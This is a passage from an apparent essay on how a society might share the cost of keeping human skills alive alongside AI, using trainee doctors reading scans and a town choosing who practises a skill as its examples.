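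Practice can put other people at risk too. If trainee doctors read scans without AI only at a clinic for people who can't afford to go elsewhere, those patients bear the risk while everyone else benefits from having trained doctors. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by having trainees write down their reading first, then running the AI before anyone acts on it. The practice then mainly takes the trainees' time, which the hospital can pay for.

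Sometimes one generation pays to keep a skill and a later one benefits. In the invented example, the people who pay 2 now may be dead by the time the skill proves worth 20. This may be fair, since they inherited skills that others had paid to keep. But it is a reason to share the cost through taxes rather than leave it to the last few people who know the craft.

When only a few people need to keep a skill, the town has to decide who they should be. By the −1/X measure, someone who has four options and gives up one to practise loses about 32 times as much as someone who has 20 and gives up one. The measure would therefore put the burden on people with money and free time, which seems fair except that if only the well-off can check what the AI does, everyone else will depend on them to object. The town would do better to pay people to practise, and to pay enough that someone with two jobs could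 give one up.
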